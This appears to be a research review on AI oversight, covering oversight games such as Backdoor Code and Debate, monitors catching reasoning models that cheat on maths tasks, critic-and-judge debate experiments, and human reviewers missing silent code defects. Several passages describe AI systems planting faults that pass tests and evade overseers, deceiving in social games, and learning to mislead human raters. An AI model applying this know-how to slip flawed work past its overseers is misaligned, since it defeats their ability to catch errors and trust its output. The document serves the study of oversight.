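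The averaging affects the main finding in Backdoor Code. The system had up to five attempts to plant a fault that worked and passed the existing tests, and if it failed, the overseer won without inspecting anything. More capable systems produced working faults more often, but each working fault was no more likely to escape notice. If a weak system plants a working fault in 40% of games and a strong one in 80%, and the overseer spots half of the faults from each, the overseer wins 80% of games against the weak system and 60% against the strong one. The strong system's deception rating is then 170 points higher, although its faults are no harder to find.

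The overseers were also shown only programs that contained a working fault, so an overseer that always raised the alarm would have won every time. It would have earned an excellent rating despite being useless for supervision, since it would also reject all the good code.

The games also differ in how often guessing wins. Guessing wins half of all debates, so the 51.7% in Debate is less impressive than its lead over the other games suggests. The judge was barely better than chance if that figure came from one step, but was right about 72% of the time in each step if it came from two equally hard ones. The Elo formula, like the basic Rasch formula, has no floor for guessing, so it predicts that a weak enough judge will lose nearly every debate. To do that, the judge would have to prefer the wrong answer consistently.

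### A borrowed scale of capability

The horizontal axis is also a problem because Chatbot Arena ratings measure which answers people prefer in ordinary conversation, and scalable oversight researchers hesitate to rely on unaided human preference. Two models with the same Arena rating can also differ greatly in their ability to deceive.

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 models play a game much like Mafia. The models trained with reinforcement learning were comparatively much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. Engels and colleagues' Mafia results suggested that capability improves oversight more than deception. Both findings can be true if the type of training matters as well as general capability, but then a forecast based on Arena ratings alone could be wrong about which side is gaining.

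*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) compared monitors of different sizes without using Elo ratings. The monitors read the reasoning of models that had learned to exploit loopholes in mathematics tasks. Larger monitors caught more of this cheating, but a monitor with 72 billion parameters was not much better than one with 14 billion. Stronger models were harder to catch. This pattern resembles the one in Backdoor Code more than the one in Debate.

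### No human overseers

Engels and colleagues tested no human overseers. Language models played both sides, and in Wargames another model narrated the story and decided who won. People influenced the results only through their votes on Chatbot Arena. Readers can't use these curves to estimate a person's chance of success, because people have no Arena rating.

Human overseers may perform differently from AI overseers. Engels and colleagues remark that the hidden faults in Backdoor Code often got past AI overseers but would typically be obvious to a human reviewer. Khan and colleagues showed human judges debates by two models that AI judges had rated 79 and −60. Under the Elo formula, the first should win 69% of its debates against the second, but the human judges' results with the two models were very similar. Both models were clearly less persuasive than the top debater, rated 141. Khan and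 colleagues concluded that people and AI judges differ in what persuades them.

The obvious remedy is to have human overseers play the four oversight games and get their own ratings, each for a stated time limit and set of tools. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso list a similar step, a human baseline for their deception ratings, as future work.

### Forecasting a wider gap

An error rate describes how an overseer does with today's systems, and researchers have to measure it again when a stronger system appears. If they know the slope, or how fast deception ratings rise with general ratings, they can predict how the overseer will do against stronger systems. For example, an overseer that leads systems of its own general capability by 200 points wins 76% of the time. If the deception rating rises half a point for each point of general rating, the overseer will win 50% of the time against a system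 400 points more capable, and 24% at 800 points. If it rises a full point, the figures are 24% and 3%. The slope matters as much as the present success rate, and none of the definitions in the earlier sections measures it.

The scale also shows how far current methods are from the standards of other industries. Engels and colleagues note that American nuclear reactors must keep the frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. To fail in only one contest out of 10,000, an overseer would need a lead of 1,600 points. A real system might face many contests a year, so meeting the same annual limit could require a larger lead.

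But the published forecasts rest on a narrow range of models, from Llama 3.2 3B, with an Arena rating of 1103, to a version of GPT-4o, with 1377. That range covers 274 points, so any chain that spans 400 points includes at least one system outside it. The success rates in the table are therefore extrapolations, which assume that the lines stay straight and that neither side reaches a plateau. Models have improved a great deal since those games in early 2025, and repeating the games with current systems would show whether the old lines predicted the new results.

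## Solving gaps and checking gaps: when a critic helps an AI judge

The Elo ratings in Engels and colleagues' study record how often an overseer wins, but not which skill it lacks when it loses. Elasky and colleagues measured solving and checking separately to find out which determines whether an AI critic helps a weaker AI judge. They found that the difference in solving ability predicted this poorly.

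### Why checking can be easier than solving

A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check, however hard the puzzle was to solve. Every row, column and box must contain each digit from 1 to 9, so checking takes 27 short inspections. Finding the digits can take a long search. The difference widens on larger grids, because checking time grows slowly with the size of the grid, while every known solving method can take exponentially longer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that anyone who can check answers can in principle also find them, by proposing candidates and testing each one. Solving is harder because of the work this search takes.

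Checking a fact, however, takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. Someone who doesn't remember that the United States Chess Federation adopted Elo ratings in 1960 would struggle to reject an AI system's answer of 1958. Recognising a fact can still be somewhat easier than recalling it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds this advantage in language models, but only within a certain range of exposure to the fact in training.

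Search tools make some facts much easier to check than to find. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studied web questions, such as one that asks for a 1992 video game matching several obscure clues. An AI agent can check a candidate answer by looking up each clue. GLM-4.5, an open model, made an average of 75 search calls to find an answer and 18 to check one. About 100 extra calls spent on checking raised GLM-4.5's accuracy from 35.7% to 45%, while about 560 extra calls spent on searching raised it only to 40.8%. On an easier set of tasks, another open model needed almost as many calls to check an answer (5.8) as to find one (6.2).

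How hard a task is to check also depends on the checker's method. Zeng and colleagues give the multiplication of two large matrices as a task where checking takes about as much work as solving, since the obvious check is to redo the multiplication. But an overseer can test whether A × B = C faster by multiplying both sides by a random list of numbers and comparing the results, which takes only three multiplications of a matrix by a list. Repeating the test with new random lists makes the chance of missing an error as small as the overseer wants. Checking is therefore harder for an overseer who doesn't know this method. Checking can also be harder than solving, as with showing that a program has no security holes.

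Even an easy check can be too hard for some checkers. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), some models improved their accuracy on small Sudoku puzzles by 50% to 300% when they filtered their own answers. Smaller models may have lacked the reasoning ability to benefit, though many of them could use filtering to improve their answers to school mathematics problems.

### Generating, judging and criticising

An overseer usually needs a specific criticism that she can check. If a model only labels a summary as flawed, she can't tell whether to believe the label. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares three abilities within the same model: writing an answer, judging whether an answer has a flaw, and pointing the flaw out.

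They put these on one scale by having the model write two answers to each question, then scoring three ways of choosing between them. The first is to choose at random, which gives the model's ordinary score. The second is to choose the answer the model judged less likely to be flawed. In the third, the model criticises both answers, a person or a program decides which criticisms are valid, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time. Both answers are right 36% of the time and exactly one is right 48% of the time, so a perfect chooser scores 84%. A chooser that finds the right answer in 80% of the cases where only one is right scores 74%.

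Both kinds of choice beat choosing at random wherever the models could do the task at all. The models' verdicts were more useful than their criticisms on summaries of stories and articles and on a type of logic puzzle, but less useful on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, the advantage of verdicts stayed roughly constant as models grew. Saunders and colleagues take this to mean that even large models have relevant knowledge that they don't put into words. But a model may also have recognised the style of writers whose summaries tended to be poor, without knowing what was wrong with a particular summary.

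Criticisms also helped people, who found 45% of planted flaws with the model's help and 27% without it. But the summaries were not very hard to evaluate, since people needed at most about ten minutes for each. The summaries also had no answer key, so the researchers had to rely on human judgements, and the experiment had shown that people miss flaws. Saunders and colleagues also warn that criticism won't always simplify a task. For example, evaluating a plan for climate change may raise economic questions whose answers depend on further predictions about the climate.

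### Which answers AI models can check

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared solving and checking on a larger scale, with 37 models and nine tasks. Their measure assumes that a solver keeps producing answers until a checker accepts one:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − solver's accuracy

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are therefore right, 22 points more than if the checker accepted everything.

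Gains were larger on competition mathematics, school mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT (a puzzle about choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition holds) than on commonsense questions, GPQA, two parts of MMLU and matrix multiplication. Lu and colleagues explain that checking a factual answer requires essentially the same knowledge as producing it, while Sudoku and 3SAT take exponential time to solve but not to check. Exponential solving time can't fully explain the gains at the sizes they used, because their Sudoku grids had only 12 of 81 cells missing and their 3SAT puzzles had at most eight variables, which allows no more than 256 combinations.

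They also report that tasks that are easy to solve tend to be easy to check, based on the models' accuracy at both. Part of this is arithmetic, since a checker that accepts every answer might score 95% on an easy task and 30% on a hard one. Verifier gain avoids this problem, and by that measure the relation remained when models checked other models' answers but disappeared when they checked their own.

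Models gained most from checking solvers of a different family and least from checking themselves. The more a solver's answers resembled the checker's own, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Another reason strong reasoning models gained little from self-checking is that they already checked their work while solving. Alibaba's Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for older families.

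The correct labels came from the puzzle rules for Sudoku and 3SAT, and from answer keys for everything else. Both are reliable for final answers, but a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still counts as correct.

### Proofs marked step by step

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had human experts label the reasoning itself. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems, most of which had no short final answer to compare. Mathematicians who had the official solutions spent over 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient support or relied on an earlier mistake, and found 58% of the steps right.

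Each model then marked its own solutions. For each problem, the researchers compared the solve rate (the share of steps the experts marked right) with the verification rate (the share of the model's marks that agreed with the experts'). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems. Pandit and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign that a checker may not need to be as strong as the solver.

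The comparison is easy to pass, however. A model that marks every step right makes the two rates equal, and one that catches more wrong steps than it rejects right ones does better. The published scores imply that Claude Sonnet 4, checking all 200 solutions, accepted about 97% of the right steps and caught about 44% of the wrong ones. It therefore agreed with the experts on 75% of steps, well above 58%, despite missing more than half of the errors. GPT-4.1 caught only about 14% of the errors, so it would tell an overseer that almost every proof was sound.

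Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require some minimum level of solving ability, since the models that were worst at checking also tended to be the worst at solving math problems. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B checked much better when it could reason at length, but a majority vote of up to 16 quick attempts was hardly better than a single quick attempt.

### A proposer, a critic and a judge

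Unlike these studies, Elasky and colleagues' experiment included a separate overseer who hears a critic's opinion and makes the final decision. A proposer writes an answer, and a critic, another copy of the same model, states whether it agrees. Both then give their arguments in two rounds, and the overseer, a weaker model, judges whether the answer is right. Because the critic is free to agree, neither model has to defend a view it would not have chosen. The experiment compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

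The judge saw the whole problem, unlike in the debates about stories the judge hadn't read. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Code was correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer was correct if it exactly matched the hidden answer grid.

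The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by always giving the same verdict. For right answers,

F1 = 2 × right answers accepted / (2 × right answers accepted + all mistaken verdicts)

The F1 for wrong answers is calculated the same way, with "wrong answers rejected" in place of "right answers accepted", and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 74 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts them all. Her accuracy is 74%, but her F1 is 85% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones, so her macro-F1 is 43%.

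Gains in macro-F1 and accuracy can therefore differ in size. When Qwen3.5-35B judged the code of a larger model in its family, debate raised its macro-F1 by 14 points over consultancy and lowered its error rate by about 7 points, from 19.5% to 12.1%. It accepted about 61% of the wrong programs after consultancy and about 33% after debate. It rejected about 5% of the correct programs in both cases. Wrong acceptances are the more harmful mistake when the verdicts serve as training rewards, because they reward a model for flawed work.

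### Three gaps

Elasky and colleagues' five pairings of debater and judge allow a comparison of three gaps that are easy to confuse:

- The solving gap is the debater's solve rate minus the judge's, when each works alone.
- The debater's verification asymmetry is its accuracy at checking answers, in the role of critic, minus its own solve rate.
- The checking gap is the critic's macro-F1 minus the judge's, when the judge sees the answer but no arguments.

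The table lists the pairings in order of solving gap and gives all gaps and gains in percentage points. The verification asymmetries and checking gaps follow from the paper's counts of critics' and judges' errors.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solve rates | Solving gap | Debater's verification asymmetry | Checking gap | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | 8.5 | 16 | 19 | 14.0 |
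| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | 8.7 | 12 | −6 | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | 13.2 | 11 | 1 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | 31.7 | 18 | 12 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | 50.0 | 28 | 16 | 14.0 |

On code, a pairing with a solving gap of 8.5 points gained 14 points from debate, while one with a gap of 13.2 points gained nothing. The two pairings with nearly equal solving gaps, 8.5 and 8.7, had very different results. Choosing the code pairing with the widest solving gap, to give the judge the most to learn, would have meant choosing one in which debate didn't help.

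The two largest solving gaps came with large gains, but both were on puzzles, so the type of task may explain the gains. A judge may also need little solving ability. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone but judged about 92% of the answers correctly after a debate.

### The critic has to be a better checker

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The first is a positive checking gap, meaning the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. All three pairings that benefited had gaps of at least 12 points. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge or was worse. The paper describes the gap for the gpt-oss models as "slightly negative", although its error counts put it at about six points.

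The best evidence for this condition comes from further tests on one pairing, two copies of Qwen3.5-122B. The debates stayed the same, and only the judge or its instructions changed. The main prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example before deciding. A simpler prompt left such instructions out. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, and the gains may differ by 0.1 because of rounding.

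| Judge and prompt | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, main prompt | 66.1% | 69.2% | 83.3% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | 74.6% | 77.4% | 84.7% | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, main prompt | 80.1% | 80.5% | 83.7% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler prompt | 78.8% | 82.0% | 83.9% | 1.9 (not significant) |

When the researchers shortened the judge's instructions, the score after debate hardly moved, while the score after consultancy rose by up to 13 points. Half of the original gain disappeared, even though both models were the same and the solving gap was still 8.5 points. The researchers consider 7.3 points the more trustworthy estimate of the gain. However, the simpler prompt is not a general fix, since it lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format.

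Debate seems to have brought each of these judges close to the critic's level, about 86%, and the gain depended mainly on how far below that level the judge started. The other pairings that benefited showed the same pattern, with the judge scoring within three points of the critic. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, as in the earlier debate studies. On code, judges still scored lower than with debate when the critic was replaced by a second consultant who defended a separate answer.

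### The judge has to test the criticism

Elasky and colleagues' second condition is that the judges examine the criticisms. Scores alone aren't enough to tell whether they do, because a judge who copied the critic's verdict would also reach the critic's level. So Claude Opus read transcripts and answered a questionnaire about each judge's reasoning, including whether the judge had worked anything out for itself.

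In the three pairings that benefited, judges did their own checking in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts. The judge gpt-oss-20B did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. For these two judges, the critic's opinion seems to have replaced their own checking.

One programming problem is to find a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted some totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, went through the sample cases and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the smallest possible total, the judge rederived it, built a test case that neither debater had tried, and rejected the program. In another debate, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that a program would fail when the input was zero.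 The judge replied with a table in which it wrongly claimed that the code handled zero separately, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The second example also suggests that a critic can help without a positive checking gap. The gpt-oss critic was a worse checker than the judge overall, but here it found a real bug that a judge could have confirmed by following three lines of code. A critic that catches different errors than the judge does can be useful even if its average score is lower, provided the judge can tell its good objections from its bad ones.

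Testing doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. In one case both debaters were right that a program was correct, but Qwen3.5-35B overruled them because of a supposed bug that the line above it made impossible.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the two conditions, because both held in three pairings and both failed in the other two. To find out whether testing matters, researchers would need to pair a much better critic with a judge that accepts its claims without testing them. Such a judge might gain as much as a careful one if the critic is honest. It would be more vulnerable to a critic that tries to mislead it, but Elasky and colleagues didn't instruct their critics to do that.

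### Other explanations for the split

Elasky and colleagues identified the conditions after seeing which pairings had benefited, and with only five pairings, other measures can fit equally well. For example, the debater's verification asymmetry was 16 points or more in the three pairings that benefited and 12 or less in the other two, so a cutoff of 14 would have separated them perfectly. The researchers reject this measure as a predictor because it was positive in every pairing. The tests with different judges also favour the checking gap, since the gain changed while the debater stayed the same.

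General capability might also explain which pairings benefited. Those pairings were the most capable, and better models may be better at criticising, checking and following complicated instructions. The researchers acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate these explanations. The estimated gains on the puzzles are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 6 to 23 points for the Gemini pairing and 6 to 26 for the Claude pairing. For the two pairings without a significant gain, the data are compatible with a gain of three or four points.

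All of this evidence comes from tasks that a program can score, and even those tasks can have wrong labels. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, debate appeared to make judges accept 90% of wrong answers, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. Some of the programs that judges accepted had been marked wrong even though they followed the instructions. An automated review later flagged problems in 57% of the tasks.

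Essays and research plans can't be checked exactly. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that the checker in such domains judges quality only approximately, so using it to choose answers improves them on average but doesn't guarantee that any of them is correct. Elasky and colleagues hope that a critic could still break a vague judgement into smaller claims that are easier to test, but they did not try this. They recommend measuring the checking gap on a small labelled sample before relying on debate. That is practical for code, but for research plans someone would first have to decide which ones are good.

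## People checking AI work: effort, confidence and missed errors

The judges in Elasky and colleagues' debates were all AI models. To measure how hard checking is for people, experimenters can give them AI work with known faults and count how many they catch. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent.

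In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, an obvious fault in the code made the automatic tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the tests but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. Participants had to pass the tests before handing in their work, and the instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

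People readily spotted the obvious faults, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

| Task | Silent defect | Found and fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 min |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 min |
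| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 min |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a person's first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 min |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 min |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 min |

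The wide range of success rates surprised the researchers, who had seen no sign of it in their pilot. It also means the 39% average depends heavily on which defects they chose. The average would have been 17% with only the first two tasks in the table and 63% with only the last two.

### Confidence, actions, time and errors caught

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight:

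- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, according to their own ratings.
- Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check, such as reading the code, rereading the requirements or running extra tests.
- Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Confidence was a poor guide to how well people oversaw the work. In 79% of the cases where people missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was highest on the easiest task, but it varied by only two-thirds of a point across the six tasks.

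People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. But people who generally rated themselves higher did not spend more time or run more tests than others. A manager could therefore learn something when a reviewer reports a less thorough check than usual, but not by comparing two reviewers' ratings.

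Counting actions would greatly overstate how well the participants did. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the required tests. In 23 of those, the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In 40, people examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26. People who had not tested for a specific risk fixed two more defects.

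The task about members' charges shows why the choice of test matters. The program ignores refunds, which a test with a charge and an equal refund can reveal because the total should be zero. A test with a cancelled charge is also relevant to the requirements, but it can't reveal this error. In five cases, people had output on the screen that exposed an error, but they didn't notice anything wrong.

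Time spent is also ambiguous. Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, but some of that difference must be the time needed to make the repair. Across tasks, longer checks did not mean better ones. People spent more time on the class times than on the charges, but fixed one defect in the class times and nine in the charges.

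Of these four measures, only errors caught shows directly whether checking worked, but the result depends on what the overseer has to do. Dissanayake and colleagues required participants to repair faulty code. If participants had only needed to reject it, their success rate would have been about 45%, because four of them recognised a defect but failed to fix it.

### 96% accuracy with most faults missed

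A reviewer's accuracy can hide missed errors when most of the work is correct. Suppose five of 100 outputs are faulty, and a reviewer rejects one of those five and approves everything else. Her accuracy is 96%, but she has caught only 20% of the faulty outputs. Someone who approved everything without looking would have an accuracy of 95%.

A stricter reviewer might catch four of the five faults and wrongly reject ten correct outputs. His accuracy is only 89%. He misses three fewer faults but raises ten false alarms, so he is the better choice if a missed fault does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. Accuracy gives the two mistakes equal weight, which is usually wrong for oversight of AI systems that could do serious harm.

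Because faults are rare, fault detection is harder to measure precisely. Catching one fault out of five is statistically compatible with a true detection rate from under 1% to about 70%. Experimenters can solve this by planting more faults, but people may then check more carefully than they would in ordinary work.

Dissanayake and colleagues' results show signs of this. Four of every six programs were faulty, and participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the other three. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but more of their checks exposed the defect, and they understood the result more often. They may have become better at the task or learned to expect defects.

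The results by task order also support this. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious fault, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the true effect could be much smaller. If it is real, though, people who work with an AI system that is nearly always right will probably catch fewer than 39% of such defects.

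### Twenty minutes of research per question

The programmers had only a few minutes for each task and little reason to care about the result. The second study in *Confirmation bias* gave people more time and a stronger incentive. It recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks, on the same kinds of subjects as Study 1. For each question, they read a long answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4.

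GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so they were no more accurate than someone who copied every GPT-4 answer. If they all used their 20 minutes, they did about 1,700 hours of research in total. Subject experts judged that only about 40% of the points on the lists were likely to help, which may be why the lists didn't improve accuracy.

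The research made people more confident, on average, in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in the group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Their confidence grew less when the answer was wrong, so the research was somewhat informative. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. Suppose a legal answer names a real rule, quotes it correctly, defines its terms correctly and then misapplies it. Someone who looks up the first three points will find them all true, but none of them helps to decide between the two options.

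Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main study. Scores in the main study were much closer together, as we would expect if GPT-4's answers pulled people's scores towards its own 75%, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. Ten people are too few to be sure, but the possibility matters for choosing overseers, because an average would not show that the AI's answers had made the best ones worse.

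### Closeness to the subject

Programmers who knew more about the subject fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so delegating work to them does not seem to teach people how to check it.

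What counts as an error is less clear when the work is a research report. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five people with advanced degrees to judge long AI-written answers to computer science questions. Four of them served as "near-experts", judging answers to existing questions close to their own fields. All five served as "deep experts", judging answers to questions they had written themselves on topics they knew intimately.

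The researchers then returned to 151 cases where a person and an AI judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant to the question. People could see the AI judge's reasons where it had given any. In both settings, they insisted on their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts were significantly more likely to switch to the AI judge's verdict, while deep experts tended to call the disagreement a matter of opinion.

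Without a reference answer, we can't tell whether the near-experts were deferring to the AI judge or learning from it. Either way, their agreement with the judge after reading its reasons is not independent evidence that it was right. An experimenter who used such revised verdicts as reference answers would be scoring the judge partly against its own output.

Greater expertise did not consistently raise or lower people's agreement with the AI judge. When people chose the better of two reports, the judge's scores matched their choice 65% of the time in the near-expert setting and 57% in the deep-expert setting. On the relevance of passages, agreement rose from 43% to 55%. The questions and one of the AI systems that wrote the reports also differed between the settings, so expertise may not explain all of these changes. Hwang and colleagues also found that two experts agreed on which report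 was better, or that both were equally good, only 55% of the time. A count of the errors a person catches in such a report therefore depends on who decides what is an error.

### Review capacity and reverted changes

In ordinary work, nobody plants faults, so companies have to rely on indirect signs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of proposed code changes grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle on average.

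The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. In open-source AI projects, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30% of those from the contributors who relied most heavily on AI agents.

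These figures measure how much attention people gave the code, but not how many faults they missed. To look for missed faults, He and colleagues used reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change. The share of reverts did not rise, and they take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that reverts leave out many defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change instead of patching it. Suppose a company accepts 1,000 changes a month, 50 of them faulty, and developers revert ten of the faulty ones. Later it accepts 3,000 a month, 300 of them faulty, and developers revert 30 of those. The revert rate is 1% both times, although the share of faulty changes has doubled, because developers now notice and revert only a tenth of the faulty changes instead of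 a fifth. That could easily happen if fewer people read the code.

Another, more comforting explanation for the steady revert rate is that the reviews the company gave up had rarely caught serious faults. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were for old code or new AI-written code. The company could learn more by giving experienced engineers plenty of time to review a random sample of approved changes again.

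### Work selected for approval

How hard an output is to check depends partly on how it was produced. The obvious faults and silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were in the same kind of short program, but the silent ones had passed the tests. An agent that keeps revising its code until the tests pass will remove most of the obvious faults before anyone reviews the code. The code that reaches the reviewer will contain fewer faults, but a larger share of them will be silent.

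Human approval can select for hidden faults in the same way. Suppose that 100 outputs are faulty, half with obvious faults and half with subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the subtle ones. A reviewer would catch 50 of the faulty outputs. Of the 50 she approves, 45 have subtle faults. A second, equally skilled reviewer would catch only nine of those 50. The detection rate falls from 50% to 18% because the first review removed most of the faults that reviewers are good at finding.

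Training on human ratings also leaves in the flaws that raters miss, and it could have a stronger effect because the model may discover new ways to look correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that after a model was trained this way, people approved more of its wrong answers, although they spent at least as long checking them. However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim.

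Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general argument that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Experimenters would have to measure how much harder this makes checking in practice, using outputs from the process they care about.
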